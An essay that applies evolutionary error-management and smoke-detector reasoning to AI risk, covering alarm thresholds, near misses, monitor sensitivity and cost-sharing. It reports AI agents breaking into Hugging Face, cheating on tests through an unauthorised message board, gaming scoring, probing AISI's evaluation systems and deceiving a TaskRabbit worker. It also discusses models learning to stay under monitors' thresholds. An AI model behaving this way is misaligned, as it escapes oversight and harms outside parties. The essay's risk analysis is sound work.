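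A population can also tolerate individual deaths when risks average out across its members. If 1,000 animals each run a separate 1% risk of dying, about 10 die. If they instead share a single 1% risk of all dying together, the expected number of deaths is still 10. But after 100 generations, the population is almost certain to still exist if the risks are separate, and has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the risk is shared. By itself, this only changes the size of the harm assigned to a miss, which has to include everything that would have followed. That is a reason for a lower alarm threshold.

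The lack of survivors also distorts the historical record, because a correct prediction of human extinction would have left no one to record it. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" as a reason for calm. For predictions of extinction, anyone able to work out that rate would get zero. The record is better evidence against people who predicted disasters that many would have survived.

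Computer scientists face a similar problem when they design systems that learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error, and so can safely try everything. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper's solution is for the learner to ask a mentor, who can steer it away from a disastrous action before it tries one. A human surgeon can mentor a machine that assists in surgery, but nobody has the experience to mentor humanity in building advanced AI, because nobody has watched another civilisation do it.

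### Deciding only once

A defender of the smoke detector argument can reply that an expected-cost calculation is just as valid for a decision that never comes up again, because it compares two options for a single decision. For example, someone who will only ever own one house still has good reason to insure it.

This reply is correct, but the calculation still needs a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to take one, so it has to come from arguments and expert judgement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments that AI systems would end up with the wrong goals and take over unless people made a concerted effort to prevent it, and says that leading experts consider the risk substantial. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical reply to such claims, calls the danger from superintelligence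 a speculative hypothesis and not "a demonstrated probability".

That description is fair, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Nobody can demonstrate the probability of an event that has never happened and could happen only once, so requiring a demonstration would rule out precautions against any unprecedented danger. The real weakness is that errors in the estimate can persist. If impalas began with a threshold for fleeing that was ten times too high, predation by lions would gradually lower it. If experts' estimates are ten times too high or too low, nothing may correct them before the catastrophe or, if there is no danger, for decades.

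The formula therefore still applies without this feedback, but the analogy with animals fails in an important respect. Animals have evolved to give many false alarms, which is some evidence that this policy suits the dangers they faced but no evidence that anyone has set a threshold for AI correctly.

### Near misses

Small failures can supply some of the missing feedback. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" only if harm has resulted, but California's SB 53 also covers some events that come before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

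An institution can tighten its safeguards after a few incidents, whereas natural selection would need many generations and many deaths to make a comparable change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a near miss when a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The model was working on a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. AISI says the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In August 2026 it reported a worse incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and had resumed most of its testing by October.

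But people have to notice a near miss to learn from it, whereas selection works whether or not anyone notices a failure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, many people called the incident a "warning shot". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the immediate consequences were limited but that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. There had been smaller warnings earlier. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. About 1,200 agents later collaborated through such a board to cheat on their test, and about 700 joined the attack.

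Counting near misses is also less informative than it seems. Suppose that 20 occur in a year and none becomes a catastrophe. We can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such near misses would become catastrophes, but at 20 near misses a year, this still allows almost three catastrophes annually. With 200 near misses, the limit would fall to 1.5%, which again allows about three a year, because the evidence in both cases is one year without a catastrophe.

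It is more useful to examine which safeguards failed and which held. If three independent safeguards stand between an escape and a catastrophe, and each fails one time in ten, all three will fail in one escape in 1,000. People can measure each failure rate without waiting for a catastrophe. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends introducing controlled faults into realistic work to see whether the wider system detects and contains them. Because the testers know where the faults are, they can count misses as well as false alarms.

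The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes the safeguards fail independently. A model capable enough to defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat all three, so the true figure could be much higher than one in 1,000. Near misses are also of little help with a danger that first appears in systems more capable than any that exist, because those systems have not yet had any near misses.

### When a familiar sign has a new cause

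Nesse describes a bodily defence that makes an illness worse. When a failing heart cannot pump enough blood, the drop in pressure causes the kidneys to retain fluid. When this defence evolved, low pressure was nearly always due to dehydration, so retaining fluid was the right response. In heart failure, the extra fluid strains the heart further, which causes the kidneys to retain even more. Doctors prescribe diuretics to break this cycle.

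Changing the threshold would not solve this problem. Kidneys that reacted to a smaller drop in pressure would only start doing harm sooner. The body detects the drop correctly, but the drop has a new cause, for which the usual response is wrong. In the terms used earlier, the share of harm that the response prevents is negative.

Fluent speech may be a misleading sign of danger. In *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), Macrine argues that throughout human evolution, anything that could hold a conversation was a living creature with its own survival at stake. Chatbots are not alive, but Macrine predicts that people will keep responding to them as agents even when they know this, and proposes the idea as a hypothesis for experiments to test. If it is right, people could fear a harmless chatbot that pleads not to be switched off and overlook a dangerous system that never speaks. Similarly, the computer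 scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that nobody worries that the video generator Sora is trying to avoid shutdown, because it does not communicate in language.

Stories about AI misbehaviour can mislead when they omit how the behaviour came about. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often described how GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be visually impaired. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers had told the model to hire someone and given it an account, a false name and a credit card. OpenAI's published version left out these instructions. The episode is still evidence that the model could deceive a person, but it is little evidence that the model would tend to do so without such instructions. A model given them might well tell this lie whether or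 not it had that tendency, so the likelihood ratio for the tendency is close to 1.

A similar surprise came in early 2026 from Moltbook, a platform where 1.5 million AI agents appeared to be founding a religion and discussing how to communicate in private. Mike Brooks's essay *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that a security investigation found that about 17,000 people controlled the agents, roughly 88 each.

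The closest parallel to heart failure would be a response that removes the sign of danger but leaves its cause. Suppose a developer retrains a model after each safety alert until the alerts stop. The training might correct any harmful behaviour, or it might teach the model to avoid only what the monitor can detect. In the second case, the developer would trust the model more, give it more freedom and be less likely to notice the next problem. Lowering the alert threshold would lead to more of the same training. To find out which had happened, the developer would need a test that played no part in the training.

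### Dangers that hide

Unlike smoke, some of the dangers that animals have long faced conceal themselves. Lions stalk their prey, and many pathogens evade the immune system. But predators and prey usually adapt to each other over many generations, while AI developers can release a model that is harder to monitor within months of the last one.

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that such monitoring depends on while AISI tested new models before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

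When a model is harder to monitor, its dangerous actions look more like harmless ones. This lowers the detector's sensitivity (d′), and changing the threshold cannot restore it. The table shows the effect of reducing d′ from 2 to 1 for the earlier 20-to-1 detector, with danger present in 5% of situations.

| Detector | Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Total loss per 1,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
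| d′ = 2, best threshold | 84% | 16% | about 350R |
| d′ = 1, threshold left where it was | 50% | 16% | about 680R |
| d′ = 1, threshold lowered to catch 84% | 84% | 50% | about 680R |
| d′ = 1, best threshold | 69% | 31% | about 640R |

Even the best new threshold leaves a loss almost twice as large as before. If the operators leave the threshold alone, they may not notice that anything is wrong. The false-alarm rate stays the same and the number of alarms falls slightly, from 193 to 176, because the detector is missing more dangers.

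The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring when dangerous models can hide from the monitor. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the monitor catches 84% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, the probability falls to about 4.5%. If it catches only 20% of dangerous models because they hide well, the probability falls to about 19%.

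A monitor's miss rate is hard to measure when the behaviour it looks for may be hidden. AISI revised a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate from examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. The institute warns that its counts of cheating are lower bounds. Cheating that people found is probably easier to detect than cheating they missed, so the true miss rate may be higher than the estimate.

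A detector can miss danger even if the model deceives no one, for instance because a careless developer left some activity unmonitored. Sidhu and colleagues add that signs of an incident are often spread across several companies, none of which sees them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents.

The analogy with animal defences breaks down if the danger adjusts to the alarm threshold. An AI system that learned what triggers a monitor could stay just below that level. Lowering the threshold would then permanently increase false alarms, but it would catch more real threats only until the system adjusted again. Operators would do better to use evidence that the system cannot control or predict, such as independent network records and random inspections.

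### Who pays for each error

An impala suffers the consequences of both kinds of error itself, losing a meal if it runs needlessly and its life if it stays too long. With AI, a company that delays a product over a false alarm bears most of the loss, but a missed danger could harm people all over the world. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small example. OpenAI ran the test that led to it, but Hugging Face suffered the attack and reported it to the police before learning whose models were responsible.

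To see how this changes the threshold, let r be the share of the response's cost that falls on one party and h the share of the harm. For that party, responding costs rR and a miss costs hH, so with full protection it prefers to respond when

**p > (r/h) × R/H.**

An animal bears both costs in full, so r/h is 1 and the ordinary rule applies. The same is true of anyone who bears an equal share of each cost, however small. With invented shares, the preferred thresholds for a delay that costs $2 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe might be as follows.

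| Party | Share of response cost (r) | Share of harm (h) | Preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| The company | 90% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 95% | 0.02% |

If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the delay is worthwhile overall but not for the company. If it is 0.1%, everyone else wants the delay even though it would do more harm than good overall. There can therefore be too many alarms as well as too few when different people bear the burdens of false alarms and missed dangers. Nesse gives the example of doctors, who may order more tests than are good for their patients because the patients bear the burden of the tests, while the doctors fear a rare but devastating lawsuit.

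Making companies pay for the harm they cause would raise h and bring their threshold closer to everyone else's. But a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so liability has no further effect once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. The company's leaders would also die in a human extinction, so they have a strong reason to be careful. Still, each leader might weigh only their own life against a very large personal gain, while the other 8 billion people would run the same risk for much less.

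The smoke detector principle still applies when the losses from false alarms and missed dangers fall on different people, but the numbers in it change. The right number of false alarms then depends on whose losses count, whereas a solitary impala bears the losses from both kinds of error itself.

### Is the fear of AI itself a false alarm?

Some critics use the theory against people who worry about AI. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) argues that strangers were so dangerous to our ancestors that people evolved to be wary of any trace of an unfamiliar mind, especially one that suggested great ability. Tracks left by 20 people, for example, are more frightening than tracks left by one. According to the article, this is why people assume that aliens and ghosts mean them harm, and why they fear clever machines. In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020),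 the psychologist Iris Berent instead traces the fear to the unsettling idea of an object with a mind.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The Zurich experiment that tried to activate hyperactive agency detection with threatening words found no effect. A better test would examine whether people who readily see intentions in random events also give higher estimates of AI risk, after allowing for how much they know about AI. The explanation also fits some worries better than others. Someone who calmly puts the risk at 2% and wants more testing may be making a cautious choice rather than acting on a distorted belief that evolution could explain.

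Even if evolution explains the fear of AI, the fear could still be correct. People probably evolved to fear snakes, and some snakes are venomous. If people would fear AI equally whether or not it was dangerous, their fear has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. Someone who put the risk at 5% on other grounds should then leave it at 5%, not reduce it to zero. Berent accepts that her explanation does not disprove the danger.

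The other grounds mainly concern goals. Shermer quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains that the usual argument doesn't assume such a psychology. A system pursuing almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources, so it may resist shutdown even without fear or ambition. Émile Torres replied to Shermer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many experts worry precisely because an AI's mind might be so unlike a human one.

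That argument may still be wrong. Mitchell objects that a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating resources and making sure nobody can stop them, and she doubts that intelligence works that way. An article in Quillette similarly predicts that developers will breed obedience into AI, as people did with dogs. These objections are better than an evolutionary explanation of fear because they concern how AI behaves and can be tested against evidence.

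The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the more reassuring view. Three months earlier, Quanta Magazine had concluded that there was no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live and destroying people to avoid shutdown, unless people told them to. The incident did not reveal a will to live, but the agents attacked another company without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the agents' attempts to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, and difficult tasks that gave them no safe way to stop. A system can therefore do unauthorised harm while pursuing an ordinary goal.

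Error management theory also predicts too little fear in some situations. Haselton and Nettle's "paranoid optimism" combines fear of outside threats with confidence in one's own efforts. AI is an outside threat to most of the public, but to its developers it is their own project, with an enormous reward if it succeeds. The theory could explain developers' confidence that they can build AI safely as easily as it explains the public's alarm. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, likewise argue that some features of AI serve evolved motives, such as the pursuit of mates and status, while others cause stress. Brooks goes further, claiming that people are blind to the dangers of AI because they did not evolve to see them.

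Riehm (2026) observes in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* that error management theory "fixes no direction on its own". Our ancestors never had to decide whether to trust a machine, so people who fear AI and people who don't can each use evolution to explain away the other's view. To show that either view is biased, researchers would have to compare people's estimates with the actual risk, and if they knew that risk, they would no longer need to ask where the fear came from.
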